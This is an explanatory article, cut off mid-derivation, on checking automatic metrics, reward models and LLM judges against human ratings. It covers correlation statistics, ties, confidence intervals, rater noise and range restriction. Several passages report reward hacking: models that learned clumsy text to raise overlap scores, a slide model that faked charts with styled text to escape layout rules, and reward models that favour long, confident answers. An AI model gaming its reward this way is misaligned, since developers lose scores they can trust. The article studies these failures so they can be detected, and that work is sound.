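# Checking automatic quality metrics against human judgement during training, and the effect of restricted samples

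## Automatic metrics, human judgement and why agreement is checked during training

An automatic metric is any procedure that scores the output of an AI system without a person reading it. Developers use such metrics on translations, summaries, chatbot answers and computer code because human rating, which most researchers still treat as the standard, is too slow and costly to apply to everything a model produces. A metric is useful only while its scores track quality as people would judge it. To check this, developers usually ask people to rate a sample of outputs and then correlate those ratings with the metric's scores. The result depends on the sample as well as on the metric. If every output in the sample is correct, or if all of them come from strong models, the correlation can shrink, disappear or even change sign although the metric hasn't changed. This is especially important during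 training, because the outputs keep changing and, if training works, improving.

### Word overlap, reward models and LLM judges

BLEU, a machine translation metric from 2002, measures word overlap between a candidate translation and one or more human reference translations. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) describes its scale as running from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. For each sequence length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the proportion of the candidate's sequences that also occur in the reference. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) defines the score as a weighted geometric mean of those proportions, with a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference. ROUGE applies a similar idea to summaries.

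A small example shows why overlap is only a proxy for quality. Suppose the reference is "The clinic opens at nine on weekdays". The candidate "The clinic opens at five on weekdays" shares six of its seven words with the reference and has a BLEU score of about 0.49, even though it gives the wrong opening time. "Doors open from 9 a.m., Monday to Friday" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

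To build a reward model, developers show raters pairs of outputs, record which one each rater prefers, and train a model to give the preferred output the higher score. The model can score outputs that no rater has seen, but it may have learned to reward features that merely correlated with the raters' choices. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) collects cases in which reward models gave higher scores to longer or more confident-sounding answers. He also argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, and that researchers working on one keep rediscovering problems already found in the other.

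An LLM judge is a language model that receives an output with scoring instructions and returns a score or a preference. It is popular largely because it needs no training data of its own, whereas a reward model typically requires thousands of human labels (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *AutoMetrics*). But a review, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), reports that the wording of the instructions can change the scores, and that fluent, wordy answers can score well while being wrong. Agreement with people also varies a lot by task. Ryan and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model the same instructions that human annotators had received on five tasks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Tau ranged from 0.03 for code suggestions to 0.33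 for the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Leaving ties aside, 0.33 means that the judge and the people agreed on about two pairs in three. The best judges available in late 2026 are much better than this model, so the spread between tasks is more informative than the level of agreement.

### Training, checkpoints and the validation study

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps. In supervised training, each step moves the model's outputs closer to a set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs for the same request, a metric gives each one a score, called the reward, and the update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and score the outputs of successive checkpoints to judge whether training is still helping and which copy to release.

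Training can produce too many outputs for people to rate them all. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a family of models that generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching. Each of its reinforcement learning stages ran for 250 rounds, with eight outputs for each of eight requests in every round, for a total of 16,000 outputs per stage. At three minutes per output, one rater would need 800 hours to rate a single stage.

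So developers check the metric with a validation study, in which people rate a sample of outputs from one or more models without seeing the metric's scores. The developers then compute how well these ratings agree with the metric's scores for the same outputs. The metric for interactive pages in *CogEvol* combined LLM judges that read screenshots with a program that operated the page's controls. Two model sizes each generated eight pages for each of eight requests, giving a sample of 128 pages. A human rater scored each page from 0 to 5 for overall quality. Spearman's rho, a correlation between two rank orders that runs from -1 to 1, was 0.71 with an early version of the judges' instructions and 0.75 with the final one.

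Those figures are respectable. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that imitate human users, reports values between 0.53 and 0.70 for its two judge-based metrics against human annotators. But the CogEvol sample, by design, mixed weak pages from a small model with strong pages from a large one. Some of the 0.75 may come from telling the two models' pages apart, which is easier than ranking the strong pages against each other.

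### Why one check before training is not enough

A validation study measures how well a metric agrees with human judgement on a particular set of outputs, and training changes a model's outputs. A metric that worked well on one kind of text can fail on another. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison of news summaries by Goyal, Li and Durrett, in which human readers preferred the summaries of GPT-3, then a new kind of system, while metrics based on reference summaries scored them lower. That study compared different systems, but a single training run can also change a model's style considerably, so a correlation measured before the run may not hold afterwards.

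The metric may also be the training target. An update can raise the score by improving quality or by exploiting a gap between the score and quality, and the training procedure rewards both in the same way. Gehrmann recounts that when researchers first used word-overlap metrics as rewards, some models learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. In *CogEvol*, a slide model began to imitate charts with styled text because the layout rules for charts did not apply to text. The developers had to add a penalty for this. Overoptimization means continuing to train against a metric after true quality has stopped rising with it.

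A milder form of this effect occurs even without training, when a system generates several candidates and uses a metric to choose among them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that do this, and said that the official ranking, based on human evaluation, would replace it.

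Successful training also weakens agreement, because bad outputs become rare and the remaining ones grow more alike. In *CogEvol*, under the early instructions, judges gave pages from the larger of two models an average of 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness, and 91% of the pages received the maximum. Scores this uniform are of little use for ranking. The instructions caused much of the crowding, since revised ones lowered the same model's average to 3.54 and the share at the maximum to 3%. However, better instructions cannot restore real differences in quality once training has removed them. When the true differences are small, errors by the metric and the raters account for more of the remaining variation in scores, which lowers the correlation.

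### The same problem in college admissions

Colleges that use entrance tests have faced this difficulty for decades. They want to know whether test scores predict later grades, but applicants they turn away never earn grades there. They can therefore compute the correlation only among admitted students, most of whom did well on the test. *The Academic Backbone*, a study of British medical students and doctors, explains that this correlation will be weaker than it would have been across all applicants, an effect called range restriction. Among students with similar test scores, other influences on grades, such as effort, health and choice of courses, account for a larger share of the differences in grades.

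The College Board, which owns the SAT, has estimated the size of the effect. Westrick, Marini and colleagues (2019), in *Validity of the SAT for Predicting First-Year Grades and Retention*, followed 223,858 students at 171 American colleges. The standard deviation of their SAT scores, a measure of spread, was 163 points, compared with 195 for everyone in that year's graduating class who took the test. Within colleges, the correlation between scores and first-year grades averaged 0.32, which rose to 0.51 after a statistical correction for the missing students. A later College Board study by Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2024), *SAT Score Relationships with College GPA*, found correlations of 0.32 before correction and 0.53 after it for students who entered in 2018. The corrected figures are estimates of what the correlations would have been if the colleges had admitted people across the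 whole range of scores.

How much the correlation drops depends on how much selection narrows the scores. Two studies of HAM-Nat, an entrance test for German medical schools, show this. In *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany*, selection cut the spread of scores by a quarter, and correcting for this raised the correlation with study results from 0.13 to 0.31. In *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* (Jaehn, Hissbach and colleagues, 2025), which used survey data, the enrolled students' HAM-Nat scores were, if anything, slightly more spread out than those of all test-takers, and the correction changed the strength of the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.36.

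Selection can distort a correlation even when scores vary widely. Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, found no significant correlation between height and points scored among 540 professional basketball players, whose heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches. Height helps in basketball, but short players reach the professional league only by being exceptional in other ways, and those strengths cancel the advantage of height among the players who got in. This compensatory selection is distinct from range restriction, but both can hide a real relation in a selected group.

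For a model late in training, the metric is like the entrance test and the human ratings are like the grades. A weak correlation between them among the model's outputs is therefore poor evidence that the metric is useless, just as a correlation of 0.32 among enrolled students is poor evidence against the SAT. Unlike admissions officers, developers can fill the gap in their sample by having people rate the weak outputs of earlier checkpoints, which either still exist or can be generated again.

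### Three questions behind one correlation

Developers tend to use a single correlation with human judgement to assess whether a metric separates good outputs from bad ones, ranks the good ones correctly, and tracks progress during training. A metric can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

If a metric scores interactive pages 1 or 0 based only on whether they respond to a click, its correlation with human ratings will probably be high in a sample where half the pages are broken. If all the pages work, they all score 1 and the correlation is undefined. The reward in *CogEvol* includes a similar check, which gave zero to 18 of the 128 rated pages however good they looked. The human rater gave 13 of those 18 pages some credit, but the group averaged only 0.32 out of 5, in broad agreement with the check. Because the check gave all 18 the same score, it could not show which were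 better than others. *CogEvol* withholds partial credit by design, because rewarding pages that do not work would teach the model to make more of them.

Oliva and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Novikova and colleagues in which word-overlap metrics could identify poor systems but had trouble separating medium-quality outputs from high-quality ones. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on making that separation. In the common method that *CogEvol* used, the model learns only from differences in score among its outputs for the same request, so once most outputs are good, everything it learns comes from how the metric ranks good outputs. In one run, the eight scores for each request became so similar that the learning signal almost disappeared, and within 200 steps the model was worse than before reinforcement learning began.

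Developers measure progress between checkpoints by averaging a metric's scores over hundreds of outputs, which partly cancels the random errors on single outputs. A metric that correlates only modestly with human judgement on single outputs may therefore still track improvement during training. Averaging does not remove errors that all run in the same direction. For example, if training makes every answer longer and the judge gives longer answers higher scores, the average score will rise whether or not the answers improve.

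The educational games in *CogEvol* show what such an error can hide. An early reward was based only on how pages appeared on screen, and under that reward a model's score for games fell by 9.7 points out of 100 during training. When the developers added a program that played the games and scored the same checkpoint again, the fall was 36 points, to 18.8. The model's gains on other kinds of page held up. Both scores are automatic, but hand testing pointed in the same direction. It found 6 of 24 pages unusable in a build that used the early reward and 3 of 30 in the model trained with the revised one, though the samples were small and the requests differed between rounds.

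People can check progress directly by rating outputs from many points in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a check on an LLM judge. Two of the researchers rated responses from 24 evaluation steps, drawn at random from different training runs, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge with an error of that size can still detect a large rise or fall in quality, but it could easily misrank two checkpoints whose responses differ by only 0.05. The researchers followed the same scoring guidelines as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applied the guidelines as a person would, but not whether the guidelines describe good responses.

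## Measuring agreement: rank correlation, its uncertainty and noisy human ratings

Researchers use several statistics to compare a metric with human ratings, and these can give quite different values for the same data. For example, suppose a model gives eight answers, labelled A to H. A person ranks them from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), and the metric's scores put them in a slightly different order. Answers A to D are incorrect and E to H are correct, which will matter later, when a sample contains only correct answers.

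| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Metric rank | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

### Four measures of agreement

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x is an answer's human score, y is its metric score, and x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

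An answer adds to the numerator if both of its scores are above average or both are below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. When there are no ties, it simplifies to

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. In the example, the ranks differ by two for E and H and by one for each of the others. The squared differences add up to 14, so rho is 1 − 84/504, or 0.83.

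Kendall's tau compares answers two at a time. A pair is concordant if the person and the metric put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, and no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Eight answers make 28 pairs. The metric reverses five of them (A and B, C and D, E and F, E and H, G and H) and puts the other 23 in the right order, so tau is (23 − 5)/28, or 0.64. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, 23/28 or 0.82. Without ties, it equals (1 + tau)/2.

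A tau of 0.64 and a rho of 0.83 therefore describe the same eight answers, and a reader who compares a tau from one paper with a rho from another could easily mistake the different statistic for a change in quality. For large samples in which both sets of scores follow a bell curve, *A comparative analysis of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2013) gives rho as (6/π) arcsin(r/2) and tau as (2/π) arcsin(r). The table applies these formulas to four values of r.

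| Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% |

The result also depends on which scores go into the calculation. An item-level correlation uses the scores of single outputs, while a system-level correlation first averages each model's scores, so each model contributes one point. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) distinguishes three ways to calculate an item-level correlation: pooling all the outputs, correlating the scores of different systems' outputs for the same input and averaging over inputs, or correlating the scores of one system's outputs and averaging over systems. Pooling can raise a metric's correlation because the metric detects that some inputs were easier than others. Comparing outputs for the same input removes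 this effect and is closer to how reinforcement learning uses the scores.

### Errors that leave the measures unchanged

None of the four measures would change if a metric added 20 points to every score or squeezed all its scores into a tenth of their former range. This is convenient when people and metrics use different scales, but it can hide large errors.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small LLM judges with nine people, using 300 answers scored from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B's scores had an r of 0.28 with the average human score and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5-7B's had an r of 0.34 and were 9.5 points too high. The correlations do not show these offsets. A constant offset is harmless if developers only want to rank outputs, but it matters if they plan to release a model once its average score passes a fixed threshold. When the judge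 and the human raters use the same scale, developers can report the average difference next to the correlation without collecting more data.

Rho, tau and pairwise accuracy also stay the same under any transformation that preserves order, but Pearson's r can change. In the eight-answer example, r on the ranks is 0.83, the same as rho. If the metric's score were 2 raised to the power of its rank, so that the scores ran from 2 to 256, r would fall to 0.61.

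Pearson's r is also sensitive to extreme points. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, compared two translation metrics that both had a rho of 0.965 with human scores for a set of translation systems. Their Pearson correlations were 0.881 and 0.971, mostly because of the system that people had rated lowest. In an invented example with a noisy metric, Deutsch and colleagues added one output that both the metric and the raters scored very highly, and r rose to 0.99 while tau was only 0.82. A few very bad outputs in a validation sample can also raise r in this way.

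Tau and pairwise accuracy have the opposite weakness, because they count every reversed pair equally. Swapping two nearly identical answers lowers the score as much as ranking a terrible answer above an excellent one, provided each mistake reverses only one pair. When both the order of the answers and the distances between their scores matter, Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting Pearson's r alongside Kendall's tau.

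### Ties

Real ratings contain many ties. Deutsch and colleagues examined translations that professional translators had checked for errors for the 2022 edition of WMT, the yearly machine translation conference. Raters gave the same score to both translations of a sentence in 53% of pairs for English to German, 42% for Chinese to English and 44% for English to Russian. Most of these ties were between two translations with no errors. Such ties become more common as systems improve, including during successful training.

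The usual version of Kendall's statistic for tied data is tau-b:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ)]

Here Tₕ is the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings and Tₘ the number tied only in the metric's scores. Suppose the person in the eight-answer example had only marked answers as correct or incorrect. Twelve pairs would then be tied in the human ratings, leaving 16 that are not. The metric scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, so all 16 are concordant, but tau-b is only 0.76 because the metric also ranks answers that the person left tied.

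Tau-b also gives no credit for predicting a tie correctly. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six translations with human error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which separates six pairs that should be tied. Their tau-b values are almost the same, 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose a pairwise accuracy that counts a pair as right if the metric orders it correctly or correctly predicts a tie. By that measure the two metrics score 0.93 and 0.60.

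Many metrics produce decimal scores and almost never tie, so this accuracy would penalize them unfairly. Tie calibration therefore treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, chosen to give the highest accuracy on the data. With the correct-or-incorrect ratings above, the metric's accuracy before calibration is 16/28, or 0.57. The best threshold treats ranks that differ by one or two as ties. This adds ten correct ties and loses three correct orderings, raising the accuracy to 23/28, or 0.82.

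Calibrated accuracy needs a baseline, because a useless metric can score well when ties are common. On the English to German data, a metric that gave every translation the same score had an accuracy of 0.534, and the best real metric reached only 0.605. The threshold may also not work on new data. For Chinese to English, the best threshold on the 2021 data worked poorly on the 2022 data and vice versa, probably because the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%. A threshold chosen early in training may therefore not suit the outputs of later checkpoints.

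Ties cause a further problem when researchers compute a correlation for each input and average the results. If a metric gives every output for an input the same score, the correlation for that input is undefined, and most software leaves it out of the average. A metric's average can therefore rise if it gives tied scores on inputs whose outputs are hard to rank. Deutsch and colleagues greatly increased the correlation of one leading metric, Metric-X, by rounding its scores to a few values. The same effect had distorted a real comparison, in which a metric called MaTESe appeared to beat Metric-X with a tau-b of 0.281 against 0.270. MaTESe's average covered 773 inputs, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 inputs where both had a value, Metric-X led by 0.296 to 0.281. The tie-aware accuracy avoids this problem because it is always defined.

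### Confidence intervals

A correlation from a validation study is an estimate, and another sample of outputs would give a different one. The standard way to calculate a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the correlation scale so that sampling errors roughly follow a bell curve. For a 95% interval, one computes z = arctanh(r), adds and subtracts 1.96 × c / √(n − b), where n is the sample size, and converts both ends back with tanh. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) lists the constants: b = 3 and c = 1 for Pearson's r, b = 3 and c = √(1 + rho²/2) for Spearman's rho, and b = 4 and c = √0.437 for Kendall's tau.

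With eight answers, the intervals are too wide to be much use. They run from 0.18 to 0.98 for the rho of 0.83, and from 0.11 to 0.89 for the tau of 0.64. Larger samples narrow the intervals, but slowly. An r of 0.5 has an interval of 0.26 to 0.68 with 50 outputs, 0.39 to 0.60 with 200 and 0.45 to 0.55 with 1,000.

The rho of 0.75 for the 128 pages in *CogEvol* has an interval of 0.65 to 0.82. That interval is probably too narrow, because Fisher's method assumes independent outputs and these pages came from only two models answering eight requests. If the judges happened to do well on those requests, rating more pages for the same requests would not reveal it.

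The bootstrap can take this grouping into account, and it does not require scores to follow a bell curve. It treats the sample as the whole population. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the correlation, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If the outputs come in groups, such as all the outputs for one request, the program should draw whole groups.

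The interval's meaning depends on what the program draws. If it draws new requests but keeps the models fixed, the interval shows how the correlation might vary for those models on other requests. Drawing new models as well shows how it might vary for other models. Deutsch and colleagues tested the options on summaries by splitting both the models and the articles in half. They computed an interval from one half and checked whether it contained the system-level correlation in the other, repeating this 1,000 times for each of three data sets. Intervals from drawing articles alone contained it 58% to 70% of the time, compared with 82% to 98% when both models and articles were drawn.

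The researchers compared these figures with a target of 95%, which is too high because the correlation in the second half is also an estimate with sampling error. A correct 95% interval for the true value would contain that estimate only about 83% of the time. Compared with 83%, drawing both may give intervals that are a little too wide, and Fisher's method, at 72% to 87%, did better than the researchers thought. Drawing articles alone still gave intervals that were clearly too narrow.

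The better intervals were wide. On SummEval, a data set of human ratings for summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems, the system-level tau of ROUGE-2, a common word-overlap metric, had an interval of −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 could therefore be ranking anywhere from 9% to 54% of pairs of systems wrongly. The 1,600 summaries gave only 16 points for the correlation, one per system, and more articles would not have added any. A training run with a dozen checkpoints has the same limit, and its checkpoints also depend on one another, which complicates testing for change.

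### Comparing two metrics on the same outputs

A common mistake when checking whether a new metric agrees with people better than an old one is to test separately whether each correlation differs from zero. These tests don't show whether one correlation is stronger than the other. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, points out that with 120 observations a correlation of 0.180 is significantly different from zero and one of 0.179 is not, although the two are nearly equal.

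Checking whether two metrics' separate confidence intervals overlap is misleading when both metrics have scored the same outputs, because the errors in their correlations with human ratings tend to move together. If the sample contains outputs that are hard to rate, both correlations fall, and the difference between them may be much more stable than either correlation alone.

Williams's test uses this fact. Let r₁₃ and r₂₃ be the two metrics' Pearson correlations with human ratings, r₁₂ their correlation with each other, and n the number of items. The test statistic is

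t = (r₁₃ − r₂₃) √[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁₃ + r₂₃)²(1 − r₁₂)³]

where K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃. Researchers compare t with Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

Suppose that two metrics have correlations of 0.75 and 0.71 with human ratings of the same 128 outputs. If the metrics correlate at 0.5 with each other, t is 0.78. If they correlate at 0.9, t is 1.52, and at 0.95 it is 2.14. Only the last value exceeds the usual one-sided threshold of about 1.66. The same difference of 0.04 can therefore be noise when the metrics are dissimilar and good evidence of improvement when they are two versions of one judge. Readers can't tell which is the case if a paper reports only each metric's correlation with the human ratings.

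When Graham and Baldwin applied Williams's test to metrics submitted to WMT in 2012, only 34% were significantly better than BLEU for a given language pair, and none was better for every pair. Non-significant results are hard to interpret, though, because the test can miss real differences. Deutsch and colleagues compared a word-overlap metric with a damaged version that used only a random share of each summary's words. The test almost never detected the difference, which they attribute to the low correlations typical of summarization. In a translation data set where correlations averaged 0.9, the test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics, but only 3 when the researchers shifted the average down to 0.6.

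They recommend a permutation test instead, which had the highest power of the three tests they compared. The test puts both metrics' scores on the same scale, randomly swaps the two scores for about half of the outputs, and recalculates the difference between the correlations. It repeats this many times and counts how often swapping produced a larger difference than the real one.

García‐Pérez simulated ten tests for this problem, including Williams's, and found that five had false-alarm rates far from the intended 5% in at least some conditions. The other five performed about equally well, but none worked well on every kind of skewed data. *cocor*, a free R package, runs several of these tests from the three correlations and the sample size.

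### Noise in the human ratings

Even a perfect metric would not have a correlation of 1 with human ratings, because the ratings contain errors. Raters lose concentration, use the scale differently from one another and change their minds. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of its variance that does not come from such errors.

The effect on a correlation follows from the formula for r. If rating errors are random and unrelated to the metric's errors, they do not change how the two sets of scores vary together, so on average the numerator stays the same. They do increase the spread of the ratings, which enlarges the denominator. Random errors in the metric have the same effect. The result is

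observed r = true r × √(human reliability × metric reliability)

If a metric has a true correlation of 0.8 with quality and no random error of its own, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.5, or about 0.57. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability gives an estimate of the true correlation. Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904.

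Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable. If one rating has reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of k ratings a reliability of kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]. Using four raters per answer raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation from 0.57 to 0.72, although the metric is the same.

The gains are larger when single ratings are very noisy. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a study in which people rated how safe streets looked in photographs. A single rating had a reliability of about 0.14, so the highest expected correlation for any model was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. With the ratings collected, the limit was about 0.74 and the study's model reached 0.26, so noise in the ratings explained only part of the gap between the model's result and a perfect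 correlation.

Noise does not always explain a low correlation. The nine human raters in Tiwari's study agreed so closely that their average rating had a reliability of 0.996. The judge models' scores were also very repeatable, and LLaMA-3-8B gave 97% of answers exactly the same score three times in a row. Correcting for noise would therefore barely change its correlation of 0.28 with the human ratings. Its errors were consistent, so repeating the same prompt cannot reveal them.

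Spearman's correction assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to the metric's. If people and an LLM judge both overrate long answers, their shared mistake raises the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further. Underestimating reliability can also push the corrected correlation above 1. A careful report gives the uncorrected correlation, the reliability and the number of ratings per output.

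Reliability also depends on the sample. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) examined an automatic speech-quality metric on 2,500 clips, each with five human ratings. Over all the clips, the metric's correlation with the ratings was 0.87, and the limit set by rating noise was 0.95. For clean recordings alone, these fell to 0.62 and 0.82. Dividing each correlation by its limit gives 0.92 for all clips and 0.76 for clean ones, so rating noise explains only part of the drop. One likely reason for the lower limit is that clean clips differ less in quality.

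### Why agreement between raters is not a ceiling

A metric can correlate more strongly with a human rater than two human raters correlate with each other, although developers often treat the correlation between raters as the best possible result. Two people's ratings both contain random error, which weakens the correlation between them. A metric can be free of random error, so when it is compared with one person's ratings, only those ratings add noise.

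Cumlin derives the exact relation between the reliability of a panel's average ratings and the correlation to expect with them. If the reliability is R, the expected correlation is R for a second, similar panel and √R for a perfect metric. He tested this on four data sets by splitting the raters into two groups and comparing the actual correlation between the groups with the value he had predicted from one group alone. For one speech data set he predicted 0.798 and found 0.801, and for film ratings he predicted 0.734 and found 0.728. The largest error was on another speech data set, where he predicted 0.258 and found 0.297.

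With a reliability of 0.5, a second panel would therefore have a correlation of 0.5 with the first, and a perfect metric would have one of 0.71. The metric in the earlier example, with a true correlation of 0.8, reached 0.57. This is higher than the second panel's correlation even though the metric is imperfect, so a result above human agreement is no reason to suspect an error in the study. A metric that only matches human agreement may still have plenty of room to improve.

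A single rater is an even lower benchmark than a second panel, so *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes two reference points. The first is how well a typical rater agrees with the average of the others, which shows when a model does as well as one person. The second is the limit for a model that predicts the true average exactly. The two can be far apart. In the SummEval coherence ratings, one crowdworker's correlation with the average of four others was 0.63, while the limit for a perfect metric against all five was 0.91.

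Noise in human ratings can also lead people to pick the wrong system when a metric would identify the right one. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, explain that averaged human ratings are unbiased but vary a lot from sample to sample, while metrics are somewhat biased but vary little. They found that some translation metrics identified the better of two systems more often than human ratings did when there were few ratings or the systems were close in quality. At WMT in 2020, the first round of human evaluation ranked a pair of systems differently from most metrics, but a second round matched the metrics.

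Metrics with a small bias have that advantage. In the same study, with noise in the human labels accounted for, BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, ranked the wrong system higher in about 9% of translation comparisons. The summarization metrics were wrong in about 28% of comparisons or more. Scoring more outputs would not have fixed those errors, because they came from bias.

### When two panels disagree

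Reliability shows whether raters agree with one another, but not whether they are rating what the developers care about. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It used the SummEval data set, in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. One LLM judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, scored all the summaries too. Across the four qualities, its scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average ratings.

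The crowdworkers' ratings were not random, which counts against carelessness as the explanation. The reliability of their average rating was between 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts. Correcting for noise therefore makes almost no difference. For coherence, it raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.03.

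A weak judge doesn't explain the low agreement with the crowdworkers either, since the experts' average ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. Across six judges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05.

Narayanan then found that the system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers were responding consistently to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared, so their ratings were useless for comparing the systems.

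The study doesn't establish why the panels differed. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. The SummEval paper reports that agreement among the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. Some of the experts' reliability may therefore come from adjusting to one another. The result also comes from only one data set, one family of judges and one prompt. Of the 13 public resources that Narayanan checked, only SummEval had the detailed ratings from two panels that this comparison needed.

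A correlation with "human judgement" means little unless the report describes who the raters were and how they rated. A developer can also run Narayanan's variance check on an ordinary validation study if the sample includes outputs from several models or checkpoints. If the ratings do not differ between models that clearly differ in quality, they are a poor standard for a metric that has to compare those models.

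### Outputs with more than one reasonable rating

The correction for unreliability treats disagreement between raters as error around a single true score, but some outputs have no such score. Whether a comment is toxic may depend on its cultural context, and a long answer may be helpful to one reader and tiresome to another. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 3 can mean that all the raters found an answer mediocre, or that half loved it and half hated it.

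Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that standard validation can choose the wrong judge when more than one rating is reasonable. Raters usually have to pick one option even if they think two are reasonable, and people and judges may make that choice differently. Suppose that 40 of 100 comments could reasonably be called toxic or not toxic, and that most people say "toxic" when forced to choose. One judge recognizes the same 40 comments as ambiguous but labels them all "not toxic". It labels the 60 clear comments correctly, so it agrees with the majority label on 60 comments. Another judge says "toxic" for all the ambiguous comments and gets 10 of the clear ones wrong. It agrees with the majority label on 90 comments and is ranked higher, although only this judge made real mistakes.

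The researchers tested this problem with five commercial language models that rated the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected by accounting for ambiguity. That figure comes from one task where disagreement is common, and the loss should be smaller for questions with clear answers, such as whether a program runs.

Their main remedy is to let raters mark every option they consider reasonable. For yes-or-no questions, it takes less effort to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are defensible. Both methods distinguish a rater who is sure from one who would otherwise have to guess, which collecting more forced-choice ratings cannot do.

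## How a restricted range changes a correlation

Range restriction usually weakens a correlation, by an amount that depends on how much of the spread in scores the sample has lost. Psychologists measure the loss with u, the standard deviation of scores in the sample divided by the standard deviation in the full population. A u of 0.6 means the sample has lost 40% of the spread.

The size of the effect also depends on how the sample was selected. Direct restriction selects on one of the two correlated scores, for example by keeping only outputs with a high metric score. Indirect restriction selects on another variable related to them, such as the strength of the model that wrote the outputs.

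### Selection on the metric score

Suppose that human ratings follow metric scores along a straight line, with random scatter that is equally wide at every metric score. Let X be the metric score and Y the human rating, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The slope of the line is then the correlation r:

Y = rX + e

The variance of Y is 1. The line accounts for r² of it, which leaves 1 − r² for the scatter, e. If developers now keep only outputs with certain metric scores, the standard deviation of X changes from 1 to u. The slope and the scatter stay the same, so in the selected sample:

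- the covariance of X and Y is ru²
- the variance of X is u²
- the variance of Y is r²u² + 1 − r²

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

restricted r = ur / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

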